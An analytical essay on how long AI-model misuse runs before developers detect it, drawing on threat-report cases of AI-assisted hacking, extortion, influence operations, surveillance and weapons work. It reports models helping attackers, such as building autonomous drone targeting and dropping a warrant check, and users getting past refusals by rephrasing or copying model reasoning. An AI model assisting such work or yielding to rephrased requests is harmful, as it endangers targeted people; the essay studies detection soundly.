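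Participants in the challenge put in many hours in total, but they mostly worked separately. A team of ten working full time would put in 3,700 hours in about nine weeks, and its members could build on one another's results. GTG-1002 used its time to build a framework that could attack many organisations at once. A contest that pays for forbidden answers gives participants little reason to build anything similar.

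Honest finders also cannot legally test a method on a real organisation without permission. The attacker in Mexico could try out GPT-4.1 on data from real breached servers. A researcher could set up an imitation network instead, but it would probably be much smaller and simpler than a tax authority's.

Many discoveries by malicious users are not flaws in the usual sense. Seven of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied excluded problems caused by a model's expected behaviour. OpenAI may reward reports outside its listed categories if they describe a direct path to harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Somebody who reported that GPT-4.1 was good at sorting through stolen data would struggle to suggest such a step, because blocking the ability would also obstruct ordinary work. The developer would instead have to look at who was using the model and where the data came from.

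Contests could cover more of this ground by testing AI agents on longer tasks. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a contest with $300,000 in prizes that Gray Swan has redesigned for agents. Organisers could supply realistic networks and artificial personal records, and give teams months to work on them. This would cost more than a week-long contest based on questions, and organisers would still have to guess which targets and data a criminal would have.

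## How long misuse ran before it was detected

The organisers of a contest see every attempt. When a malicious user finds something the contestants missed, the developer has to notice it in ordinary traffic, and the harm depends partly on how long that takes.

### Five dates in a case

The first misuse is the first time somebody uses the model for the harmful work. The first signal is when the developer becomes aware of the case, through an alarm that somebody reads, a tip or an investigator's search. The ban is when the developer closes the accounts it has found, and publication is when the developer or somebody else tells the public. The effective fix is when the method stops working on the developer's models for everyone.

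The detection lag is the time from the first misuse to the first signal of it. The time from that signal to the ban shows how quickly the developer acts, although investigators may delay a ban deliberately so they can watch one account to find others. Publication often comes months later, and its date is a poor guide to the earlier ones.

GTG-1002 is one of the best-dated cases. MITRE places the campaign in September 2025, but Anthropic has not said when the group's method stopped working on Claude.

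The table lists the dates for the main cases, including several from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A dash means the source gives no date. The table has no column for the effective fix because none of the sources dates one. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so the bans it does not date fall within that period.

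| Case | First misuse | First signal | Ban | Publication | Length given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | — | Late July 2024 | — | Microsoft, 10 Jan 2025 | — |
| North Korean accounts | None | 22 Oct 2024 | 22 Oct 2024 | Anthropic, 27 Aug 2025 | — |
| GTG-5004, ransomware seller | Probably by 17 Jan 2025 | — | — | Anthropic, 27 Aug 2025 | — |
| Vietnam campaign | — | — | — | Anthropic, 27 Aug 2025 | Nine months |
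| GTG-2002, extortionist | — | June 2025 | — | Anthropic, 27 Aug 2025 | One month |
| "Stop News", second run | Possibly Jan 2025 | By Aug 2025 | By Oct 2025 | OpenAI, Oct 2025 | — |
| GTG-1002 | Sept 2025 | Mid-Sept 2025 | Over the next ten days | Anthropic, 13 Nov 2025 | — |
| "Fish Food" content farm | By Aug 2025 | By 26 Jan 2026 | — | OpenAI, 25 Feb 2026 | — |
| French agency's fake news sites | — (sites registered mid-2025) | 11 Sept 2025 | Dec 2025 or later | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | — |
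| Plan against Japan's prime minister | Mid-Oct 2025 | By 28 Nov 2025 | — | OpenAI, 25 Feb 2026 | — |
| "Trolling Stone" comments | By 26 Oct 2025 | — | — | OpenAI, 25 Feb 2026 | — |
| Mexican agencies | 27 Dec 2025 | By late Feb 2026 | By 25 Feb 2026 | Gambit, 24 Feb 2026 | About seven weeks |
| Fake dating apps | — | — | By Aug 2026 | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | Two weeks in April 2026 |
| GTG-50029, hacktivist | Spring 2026 | — | By Aug 2026 | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | One month |
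| GTG-50014, one stolen key | — | — | By Aug 2026 | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | Three weeks |
| GTG-50020, attacks on AI companies | — | — | By Aug 2026 | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | Four days |
| GTG-10007, exploit collectors | — | — | By Aug 2026 | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | — |
| GTG-20006, Russian spies | — | — | By Aug 2026 | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | — |
| Chikungunya platform | — | May 2026 | May 2026 | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | — |
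| Bird flu researcher | — | May 2026 | — | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | Several weeks |
| Orthopoxvirus relay | — | — | By Aug 2026 | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | Days |
| Toxin researchers | — | — | May 2026 | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | — |
| Malaysian election platform | — (news site registered 10 May 2026) | — | By Aug 2026 | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | — |
| Russian drone-software team | Mid-May 2026 | — | By Aug 2026 | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | — |
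| AI-built zero-day exploit | — | — | — | Google, May 2026 | — |

Apart from the North Korean accounts, which never sent a prompt, only GTG-1002 and the Mexican breach have reasonably firm dates for both the start of misuse and its detection. The lag was at most two weeks for GTG-1002, counting from the first confirmed attack, and about eight weeks for the Mexican breach if Gambit's message was the first signal. For a few other cases, the lag can be given an upper limit. For the rest, the sources report at best how long the activity lasted.

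### A month of extortion

The case of GTG-2002, the extortionist who posed as an authorised security tester, shows why a campaign's length should not be taken as the time it took to detect. Anthropic counted at least 17 organisations potentially affected "in just the last month", including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude Code helped the extortionist break in and decide which data to take, and it used stolen financial records to work out how much to demand.

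The extortionist threatened to publish stolen data instead of using ransomware. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and direct demands occasionally went higher. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay. At 17 victims a month, each week of delay in detection would have meant about four more victims, and the deadlines were so short that the extortionist could have finished extorting most of them before an investigation began.

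We can judge from the month how fast the extortionist worked, but not how long Anthropic took to notice. Anthropic's November 2025 report dated its findings about this kind of attack to June 2025, so the "last month" may have been the month before the discovery, or the attacks may have continued into the summer. The first seems more likely, because Anthropic would presumably have banned the accounts soon after finding them. But the extortionist could have been active before that month, with fewer victims or none that Anthropic could identify.

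Anthropic found this case through threat hunting and then began developing a classifier for such attacks, along with another detection method for its routine checks. An automatic system flagged GTG-1002 a few weeks after the August report. Anthropic doesn't say whether that system was one of the two it had begun developing.

Other durations in the table may cover only the period that investigators examined. For the fake dating apps, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. The studio behind the apps had built more than 20 of them and recruited real people to handle video calls. It probably did not set up this operation and start using Claude within those two weeks.

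Deleted records can have a similar effect. If a developer keeps conversations for 30 days and discovers a campaign after eight weeks, the earliest misuse its investigators find will date from at least three weeks after the campaign began. The longer a campaign runs before it is discovered, the more likely the developer is to have deleted the records of its beginning.

### When the clock starts

It can be unclear how long misuse ran before it was detected, even when several dates in a case are known. A French digital advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite political stories for about 70 fake news sites that looked like independent local newsrooms. It registered the sites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and supported them with more than 250 fake commenting accounts on X. The network took different political sides in different countries, apparently depending on who was paying.

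Anthropic says it detected signs of coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes. If investigators noticed this that day, they detected the operation two or three months after the sites were registered. But Anthropic did not disrupt the operation until December at the earliest, at least 11 weeks later. The late ban makes it plausible that investigators discovered the operation later and found the September articles when they looked back, in which case detection could have taken several months longer.

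Anthropic says it disrupted the network "early, before it could build an authentic audience". The sites had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, so the disruption was early only in the sense that few real people were reading them. Even a long delay in detecting a propaganda site does little harm if nobody reads it, but the same delay can be disastrous with an extortionist, who can do serious harm in an afternoon.

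A Russian team that developed drone software created its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began the weapons work in mid-May 2026. Anthropic banned the accounts by the end of August, so it detected the weapons work within about three and a half months. That upper limit more than doubles if the misuse is considered to have begun when the team created its first account.

Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which did only ordinary freelance work. Only the ninth is relevant to dangerous misuse, so the later date is the better starting point for measuring how long the misuse ran. But the team broke Anthropic's rules from the beginning by using rented servers to get around the block on access from Russia. A location check could in principle have caught them before the weapons work began.

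The delay mattered because the team was making progress. It used Claude Code to build software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human decision. It had trained an image classifier on footage of combat in Ukraine and loaded some of its code onto circuit boards. Anthropic found no sign that the team was a Russian state body, although the team's members claimed to have state funding.

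There is no public start date for the misuse by GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group that had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products recognised it. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian hacking operation. The group stole mail from at least two makers of drone components and spent several days working out how a drone's vision system was designed. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

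Now that thieves can use AI agents, the amount of data they steal is no longer good evidence of how long they needed. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so the amount of work the group did doesn't mean it had been using Claude for many months.

The group also tried to stop its victims from noticing. When it took over WhatsApp accounts, it suppressed the receipts that would have shown somebody was reading the messages, and some of its malware blocked security updates. These measures made victims less likely to raise the alarm, but they didn't hide the work from Anthropic. In July 2026, Microsoft reported on one of the group's methods, which used hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware to guests. Anthropic doesn't say whether it knew about the group by then.

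### Upper limits from OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI seldom gives the date of a ban, but it often dates the public evidence its investigators collected. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

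OpenAI recorded the number of views on the campaign's YouTube videos on 28 November, so its investigators must have known about the campaign by then, at most about six weeks after the first request. The user's account was still open at the end of October, so the refusal had not led to an immediate ban. Either nobody at OpenAI had seen the refusal or investigators had decided to keep watching. Social media platforms can see a hashtag spreading in public, and according to the user, they removed almost 200 of the campaign's fake accounts within the first few days.

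The six weeks apply only to the plan against Takaichi. The same user had asked ChatGPT to edit other progress reports, some describing harassment of Chinese dissidents that went back to 2023. OpenAI doesn't say when the user first asked for this help, so it could have taken much longer than six weeks to detect the user.

Other cases lack even an upper limit on the lag. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, was generating comments with ChatGPT by August 2025. OpenAI was examining the accounts that posted such comments by 26 January 2026. The user might have started well before August, and OpenAI might have known about the misuse well before January, so the lag could be anything from days to more than five months.

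OpenAI exposed "Stop News", a Russian influence operation, in October 2024. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a new set of accounts and a TikTok channel whose AI-generated newsreader was appearing by January 2025. OpenAI cannot confirm which company's model made the newsreader, and does not give a date for the first script. If the operators were already writing the scripts with ChatGPT by January, they were back within about three months of their exposure.

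### What continued after the ban

Detecting misuse quickly helps less if the user already has what they wanted. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Anthropic banned the consultant, which disrupted the design work, but the finished platform runs on local AI models, so Mali's state intelligence service could go on using it.

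A group developing guided weapons in northern Yemen had also prepared to work without Claude. It used Claude Code to write guidance software and got as far as firing a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked offline. Misuse involving software like this should be detected before the user can continue alone, which may be long before the campaign ends.

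Other users have to come back because they still need the model. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, which was using Claude's reasoning to train its own models. At its peak, the operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. The misuse was very conspicuous, and Anthropic evidently knew about it before it ended, so the campaign lasted as long as it did because it was hard to stop, even once detected.

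Another company trying to copy Claude sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger operation. If it had been banned after the test, it would still have known which techniques worked.

A user can also switch to another developer's models, where detection has to start again. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z". The following year, Anthropic exposed an operation that OpenAI linked to the same actor. Each developer can measure how long it took to detect the misuse on its own models, but the actor had more time in total than either measurement would show.

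### Why detected cases mislead

Suppose that a developer detects an active campaign at a constant rate *d* per month. Campaigns also stop on their own at a rate *s*, perhaps because the user has finished the job or switched to another model. A campaign then ends, in one way or the other, at a combined rate of *d* + *s*. It lasts on average

1/(*d* + *s*) months,

and the share of campaigns that the developer ever detects is

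*d*/(*d* + *s*).

For example, assume equal numbers of noisy campaigns, with *d* = 0.5, and quiet ones, with *d* = 0.02, and let *s* be 0.1 for both. If neither kind stopped on its own, the developer would have about a 39% chance of catching a noisy campaign within a month and a 2% chance of catching a quiet one. All of the inputs are assumed, because no developer has published the data needed to estimate them.

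| | Noisy | Quiet | All campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share ever detected | 83% | 17% | 50% |
| Average length | 1.7 months | 8.3 months | 5 months |
| Average time to detection if none stopped on its own | 2 months | 50 months | 26 months |

The developer never detects half of the campaigns, and those last 7.2 months on average. The campaigns it does detect last 2.8 months on average, and 83% of them are noisy. Somebody who read only about the detected cases might therefore overestimate how many attackers are noisy and how often the developer finds them within three months.

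The 26 months measure how hard the campaigns are to detect, but they don't predict how long campaigns will run. Most quiet campaigns would stop long before anybody found them, which is not reassuring if they stop because they have succeeded.

Better detection can raise the average length of published cases. Suppose the developer improves its threat hunting and raises *d* for quiet campaigns from 0.02 to 0.1. It then detects half of them instead of a sixth, and the average length of all campaigns falls from 5 months to 3.3. But the average for detected campaigns rises from 2.8 months to 2.9, because they include more of the long, quiet ones. A rising average in a company's threat reports would therefore not show that the company was detecting misuse more slowly.

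Real detection rates vary over time. A user may become careless after months without trouble, which raises the rate, or learn which requests cause refusals, which lowers it. A new classifier run on old records can also uncover many past campaigns at once. The bias would remain as long as some campaigns are much easier to detect than others and some stop before anyone notices.

Threat reports add a further bias because developers can include only the cases they have found by the time they write. A report published in September 2026 could include a campaign that began that March and took one month to detect, but not a similar one that took ten months. When misuse is increasing, many campaigns have started recently, so campaigns that were detected quickly will be overrepresented among the known cases.

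The two reasonably well-dated lags fit the distinction between noisy and quiet campaigns, since GTG-1002 used Claude far more heavily than the Mexican attacker did. But two cases can't establish the pattern, and the Mexican case might never have been included in the table if the server hadn't been exposed.

A developer could learn more about detection times by running imitation campaigns. Its staff could create accounts, use them to carry out harmless versions of known attacks at different speeds, and measure how long investigators who didn't know about the exercise took to find them. The developer would know exactly when each campaign began and could count the ones that nobody found. But the staff would have to be as careful as real attackers, and they could imitate only the kinds of misuse they had thought of.

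### Comparison with hacked networks

Companies that investigate network break-ins have for years measured something similar called dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone detects the intrusion. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes a figure for it in its annual *M-Trends* report. The 2025 edition, which covers investigations in 2024, gives a worldwide median of 11 days. The median was 10 days when victims found the intruder themselves and 26 days when an outsider other than the attacker told them.

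A dwell time of eleven days is close to the upper limit for GTG-1002 and far below the eight weeks in the Mexican case, but the measures differ. Dwell time runs from when the intruder enters the victim's network until somebody detects the intrusion, even if the model's developer knows nothing about it. The detection lag starts when somebody first misuses the model, which may be earlier if they use it to prepare.

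GTG-2002's victims learned of the theft from a ransom note, so their dwell time ended then at the latest, but the extortionist could keep using Claude against other organisations. GTG-1002, by contrast, apparently passed its access to other teams, so the dwell time in some networks may have continued after the ban.

Extortion also shortens the average dwell time, because criminals who want a ransom have to announce themselves. Someone misusing an AI model rarely has any reason to contact its developer. Mandiant's 11 days is a median, while the 2.8 months in the example above is a mean, which is more sensitive to a few very long cases, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

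Mandiant's figure has the same selection problem as the threat reports. It covers only intrusions that somebody discovered and Mandiant investigated, so it omits spies who left unnoticed. But network defenders can often find traces of an old intrusion on the victim's computers, whereas an AI developer that has deleted a conversation may have nothing left to search.

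## How much of what users discover reaches the developer

A developer's investigators can find misuse that triggered no alarm if they know what to look for, but they sometimes need a clue from outside. Journalists, police, security firms and other developers come across evidence that never passes through the developer's systems, such as a leaked budget or a server left open to the internet.

### Who noticed first

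When developers explain how they learned of a case, they have usually found it themselves. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations, which are covert attempts to shape public opinion. The company found seven through its own detection systems or investigations and two through tips. Anthropic doesn't mention a tip in any of the report's six weapons cases.

| Who noticed first | Case | Developer |
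|---|---|---|
| The developer's automatic systems | GTG-1002, chikungunya platform | Anthropic |
| The developer's investigators | GTG-2002, Vietnam campaign | Anthropic |
| A civil group | Central African radio operation | Anthropic |
| Writers of public reports | North Korean remote workers | Anthropic |
| Another AI developer | Kenyan campaign | Anthropic |
| A social media company | "No Bell" articles about Africa | OpenAI |
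| A security firm | Mexican breach (apparently) | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Police | Las Vegas bombing (apparently) | OpenAI |

These categories are rough. Anthropic found the French agency's fake news sites through "ongoing investigations into influence operations in the region", and something outside the company may have prompted those investigations. For most of its hacking cases, Anthropic doesn't say how it first noticed the attackers. Outside information may therefore have contributed to more than two cases in nine.

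The "No Bell" case shows how useful an outsider's clue can be. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from Meta, the owner of Facebook. A user who was probably in Russia had ChatGPT write articles that praised Russia and criticised Western countries. African news websites published many of the operation's articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a supposed Norwegian-trained academic who does not seem to exist. Each company had evidence that the other lacked, since Meta could see the Facebook pages that spread the material and OpenAI could see the Russian-language instructions that the user said came from a manager.

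### A radio station in Bangui

Radio Lengo Songo broadcasts from Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded it in 2017, according to *Manufacturing enemies* (2026) by All Eyes on Wagner, a project of the investigative group INPACT. With several media partners, All Eyes on Wagner studied 1,400 leaked pages from Politology, Wagner's former influence branch, which Russia's foreign intelligence service took over in December 2023.

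The leak shows that Politology spent about $1.5 million on influence in the country between January and October 2024. Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda machine* describes a budget of nearly $100,000 for May 2024, part of which went to running the station. The station had dismissed an earlier investigation by Forbidden Stories as "false allegations".

INPACT tipped Anthropic off to the operation and confirmed who was involved. Anthropic then found an account belonging to a Russian speaker in Bangui who ran the station's daily production. The user chose the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, posts and briefings. The user told Claude to avoid formatting that would make the text look AI-generated. Claude also wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The user kept files on opposition politicians and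 produced forged letters from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry.

The user wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The station had made a dangerous accusation of this kind before. In May 2024, it published a photograph of Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American aid organisation, and called him an American spy, three days after Wagner men had seized him. He says that they beat him and threatened to kill him. A court later sentenced him to ten years in prison, and he was released in April 2026.

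Anthropic had records of the conversations, but many of them must have looked like ordinary newsroom work. INPACT knew who owned the station and what it was for. All Eyes on Wagner's article does not mention Claude, so its readers could not have learned that a model was writing some of the material. Only the two sets of evidence together showed that Claude was helping a foreign intelligence service pose as a local broadcaster.

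### Fifty tweets at a time

The Kenyan campaign was much smaller. OpenAI told Anthropic about "recidivist activity" on its own platform, which presumably means somebody had returned after a ban. Anthropic looked for similar activity in Kenya and found a user who had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets meant to look like the opinions of ordinary Kenyans.

Many of the tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The same person also used the template to advertise shops, with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic did not identify the person, found no evidence that the government was involved, and concluded that the campaign had not reached any real audience.

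A request for 50 tweets is ordinary marketing work, so Anthropic might not have noticed the political campaign without the tip. OpenAI does not appear to have published its own account of the case, which leaves it unclear whether the user used both companies' models at once or turned to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT.

This exchange is more encouraging than what Longpre and colleagues found about jailbreaks, which developers seldom seem to report to one another. Developers may find it easier to warn a competitor about a bad user than about a flaw, because reporting a flaw means admitting that their own model has it.

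### North Koreans with remote jobs

Anthropic used public reporting to find a large number of accounts belonging to North Koreans who had taken remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. Their salaries help pay for North Korea's weapons programmes. The FBI estimates that such schemes bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, a figure that includes workers who didn't use Claude.

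Almost nothing they asked for was harmful in itself. The harm came from who was asking, so a safety classifier would have had little reason to block the requests. According to Anthropic's August 2025 report, 61% of their activity was work on the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% was general programming, 10% was preparation for job interviews and 3% was work on servers. About 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job.

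The workers had discovered that Claude could make up for skills they lacked. North Korea used to train such workers for years at its best universities, which limited how many it could send out. Anthropic concluded that the people it found could not write basic code or communicate professionally without help. To illustrate this, it published simulated prompts, including a question about what a smiley emoticon means.

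The conclusion is plausible but may be too strong, because Anthropic could see what the workers asked Claude but not what they did without it. Competent programmers also ask simple questions when a model can answer them in seconds.

Pre-release tests would probably have missed this misuse, because they mostly check for harmful answers. After this case, Anthropic improved its tools for comparing accounts on its platform with known traces of malicious groups, so it should find the relevant accounts faster the next time it receives an outside report.

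### The bombing in Las Vegas

Police sometimes learn only after an attack that the attacker used a chatbot while planning it. On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded, slightly injuring seven people. Six days later, Las Vegas police announced that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT while planning the attack and had asked it about explosives.

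OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given him information that was already public and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. The company said it was helping the investigation. It did not say in its statement whether any of its systems had flagged the conversations before the attack.

The police could prove that the user went on to act, which a developer can rarely establish from a conversation. Many people ask about explosives because of a novel, a news story or a job. An investigator who reads such questions in advance has to guess which person is dangerous, whereas the police knew only because the user had already acted.

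### The Chinese operator who also used other models

A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, and also had it edit progress reports on wider "cyber special operations". OpenAI learned a great deal about a large influence operation from those reports.

The plan against Takaichi had six parts, including spreading negative comments about her, sending Japanese politicians complaints that seemed to come from foreign residents, and stirring up anger about American tariffs. After ChatGPT refused to help, the user returned with a progress report that covered five of the six parts, so the plan had apparently changed little.

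OpenAI searched online for traces of the campaign and found one of its hashtags on X, the blogging site Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art website. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, which suggests that the operators used another company's model for at least some of the work.

The user's reports described a far larger effort, with 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere. The provincial teams had reportedly experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download, and used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. OpenAI could not confirm this because any such work would have taken place on the operators' own computers.

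Reports to superiors tend to make the work sound impressive, so OpenAI was right to look for independent evidence. The user described a false announcement of the dissident Jie Lijian's death, with pictures of a gravestone, and OpenAI found that Voice of America had reported on such a campaign in 2023. But the user also admitted that of more than 50,000 posts one unit had made on Western platforms, fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments.

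OpenAI therefore knew who the user was and roughly how the operation worked, but knew very little about what the other models had contributed. If the user had polished the reports with Qwen too, OpenAI would have seen just one refused request.

### The account, the capability and the difference it made

A developer can identify a malicious account without learning exactly what its owner discovered about the model. It can also know what the model did without knowing how much that contributed to the harm. Threat reports identify malicious accounts much better than they measure the model's contribution.

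The evidence against an account is often strong. Investigators can combine the conversations with network addresses, payment details, working hours and information from partners. Even when they can't name the person, they usually know enough to justify a ban.

Developers have a less complete picture of what the model was able to do. A researcher in China had Claude help build electronic warfare software, with about 16 modules for detecting and jamming an opponent's radar and choosing which air defences to attack first. The researcher went through 12 versions and changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. This shows that Claude would help with the work over a long period. But Anthropic cautions that its count of the weapon systems mentioned shows what the researcher was interested in, not what the software achieved. Measuring that would require testing the software against real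 radars.

The model's contribution is even harder to judge, because it depends on what would have happened without the model. Anthropic compares the speed, scale and depth of an operation with and without AI, but it can observe only the version with AI. Without AI, a skilled attacker might have taken a week longer to do the same work, and a beginner might have given up.

The evidence occasionally allows a rough comparison between the effect of a model's writing and the effect of an account's following. In the case of the Russian propaganda network Rybar, OpenAI found that a user had produced seven tweets from a single prompt, and that six X accounts had each posted one of them. The most popular tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Since the same model wrote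 all the tweets at once, the number of followers probably mattered far more than the writing, though the model may still have saved the user time.

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which drew on data from Anthropic, puts attackers' use of AI for uncommon techniques at less than 2.5%. TechTarget describes this as a share of all AI-assisted actions, while theCUBE Research seems to apply it only to malware development, and defines uncommon techniques as those with few earlier examples. On either reading, attackers mostly used AI for things that other attackers already knew how to do. AI may still have helped them a lot, because a common technique can be new to the person using it, as when the North Korean workers needed help with some of the most ordinary programming tasks.

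### A study of 832 banned accounts

In Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK and recorded 13,873 observations. The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Risk formulas often multiply such factors, so a single zero makes the total zero. The researchers added them instead to avoid overlooking, for example, someone who had built working malware but had no known victims. The score therefore measures how much an account should worry Anthropic. It does not predict whether an attack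 will succeed, and the points for the model's contribution are based on judgement rather than experiment.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Users asked for less help building tools in advance and more help with tasks inside a network they had already entered, such as finding user accounts and copying data out automatically. Guru and colleagues think attackers are moving towards more dangerous uses, but they acknowledge better detection may have contributed to the rise.

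Some of the rise in the share of riskier accounts is probably real, not just a result of better detection. Anthropic caught about 0.5 riskier accounts for every low-risk one in the first half, and about 1.3 in the second. If the true mix of users had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching riskier accounts, relative to the others. That is possible, since it was adding new detectors for serious attacks that year.

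Another reason for caution is that Guru and colleagues left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to identify the techniques. An attacker who used Claude briefly, split the work among many accounts or had zero data retention was less likely to be included. The 56% is therefore a share of the well-documented accounts that Anthropic caught, and it can't be generalized to all malicious users.

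The study is more useful for identifying what the dangerous accounts had in common. Only 54 accounts used Claude for help moving between machines inside a network, but they averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The scoring method may explain part of this difference, since an attack on a live network is bound to look serious. The user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score.

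Counting techniques was also a poor way to identify the worst attackers. GTG-1002 had the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because its framework let Claude carry out one step after another without waiting for a person. ATT&CK has no category for this, so a developer could record every technique correctly and still miss the group's most important discovery.

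### Estimating the unseen from two lists

Biologists often estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, and counting how many marked animals appear in a second catch. Two developers could estimate the number of malicious users in a similar way, by comparing lists of those they have caught. Suppose one developer has caught 40 users, another has caught 30, and 12 users are on both lists.

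The second developer caught 12 of the 40 actors on the first developer's list, or 30%. If it is equally good at catching everybody else, its 30 actors should be about 30% of the total. The estimate is therefore

40 × 30 / 12 = 100 actors.

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different actors, which leaves 42 of the estimated 100 that neither developer has seen. Because the overlap is so small, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain, and a reasonable range for the total is about 65 to 130.

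The method assumes that being caught by one developer does not affect the chance of being caught by the other. Tips between developers break this assumption. Suppose the second developer tells the first about six actors that the first had missed. The first developer's list grows to 46 and the overlap to 18, so the estimated total falls to 46 × 30 / 18, or about 77. The number of unseen actors appears to drop from 42 to 19, although the developers still know about the same 58. The Kenyan user would create this problem, because Anthropic found that account through OpenAI. The developers could avoid it by leaving out the cases they learned about from each other.

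Differences in skill are harder to correct for. Suppose there are another 100 actors who are so careful that neither developer ever catches them. The lists and the estimate of 100 would stay the same, but the true total would be 200, with 142 actors unseen. Less extreme differences also make the estimate too low, though by less. An actor who is careless with one developer is probably careless with the other, which makes the overlap between the lists larger than it would be by chance. The estimate is therefore less reliable for actors who hide well than for the kind that developers already catch.

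Other problems can make the estimate too high. If the developers failed to recognise three of the 12 shared actors because they had used different names, the overlap would be nine and the estimate 133. Actors who use only one company's models also reduce the overlap, since the other company could never have caught them. To count the overlap accurately, the two developers would have to agree on what counts as one actor and compare identifying details in private. Outsiders can't do this with published reports, because one company uses GTG numbers and the other uses names like "Fish Food".

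### Downloaded models

Even if developers cooperated perfectly, they would not see what people do with downloaded models. If a user finds a new way to cause harm, the organisation that released the model will learn about it only if someone else finds evidence.

Much of the known malicious use of downloaded models came to light because the users also had accounts with a company that monitored them. The Chinese police operator mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen to ChatGPT. The researcher building the electronic warfare software ran a private model on an internal network and connected the software to it, but also used Claude. In Mali, the consultant's surveillance platform used its local models to write files on people from their phone records, and Claude had removed the warrant requirement from that part of the system at the consultant's request.

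Anthropic could describe the designs in some detail but could not see what the local models later produced. In the Malian case, it could not tell from its own records whose files the intelligence service had asked for. A more careful operator who used only local models would not appear in any developer's threat report.

Downloadable models are getting better, so people have less reason to use hosted ones. A criminal may still choose a hosted model because it is more capable or easier to use. As those advantages shrink, developers may see fewer malicious users, which could look like an improvement in safety even though the users have only moved to downloadable models.

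Copying can also transfer abilities from hosted models to downloadable ones. Anthropic found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even if few of the answers concern those subjects. The copy does not have the original's safeguards. If its makers release it for download, people can use those abilities without anyone monitoring them.

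### Has iterative deployment worked?

The best argument for releasing models in steps is that developers have learned things from real misuse that they would probably not have thought to test. Developers would have found it hard to predict in a laboratory that North Korean workers would use a chatbot to keep jobs they could not do without it. If Anthropic had tested Claude on one hacking technique at a time, it might also have underestimated what a framework like GTG-1002's could do.

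Anthropic has changed its safeguards in response to these discoveries. After the sale of AI-written ransomware, it added ways to detect when users upload, modify or create malware. After studying banned accounts, it extended its classifiers and other detectors to cover the behaviour it found among the highest-risk users. It has also added classifiers for explosives and weapons development, and uses its findings to train its models.

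Anthropic learned exactly where a safeguard was weak from one Chinese surveillance case. Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but the user rephrased the request and got a document that named ten private citizens for the police to control. Anthropic can test its safeguards against a specific example like this, which it could not do with only a general worry about surveillance.

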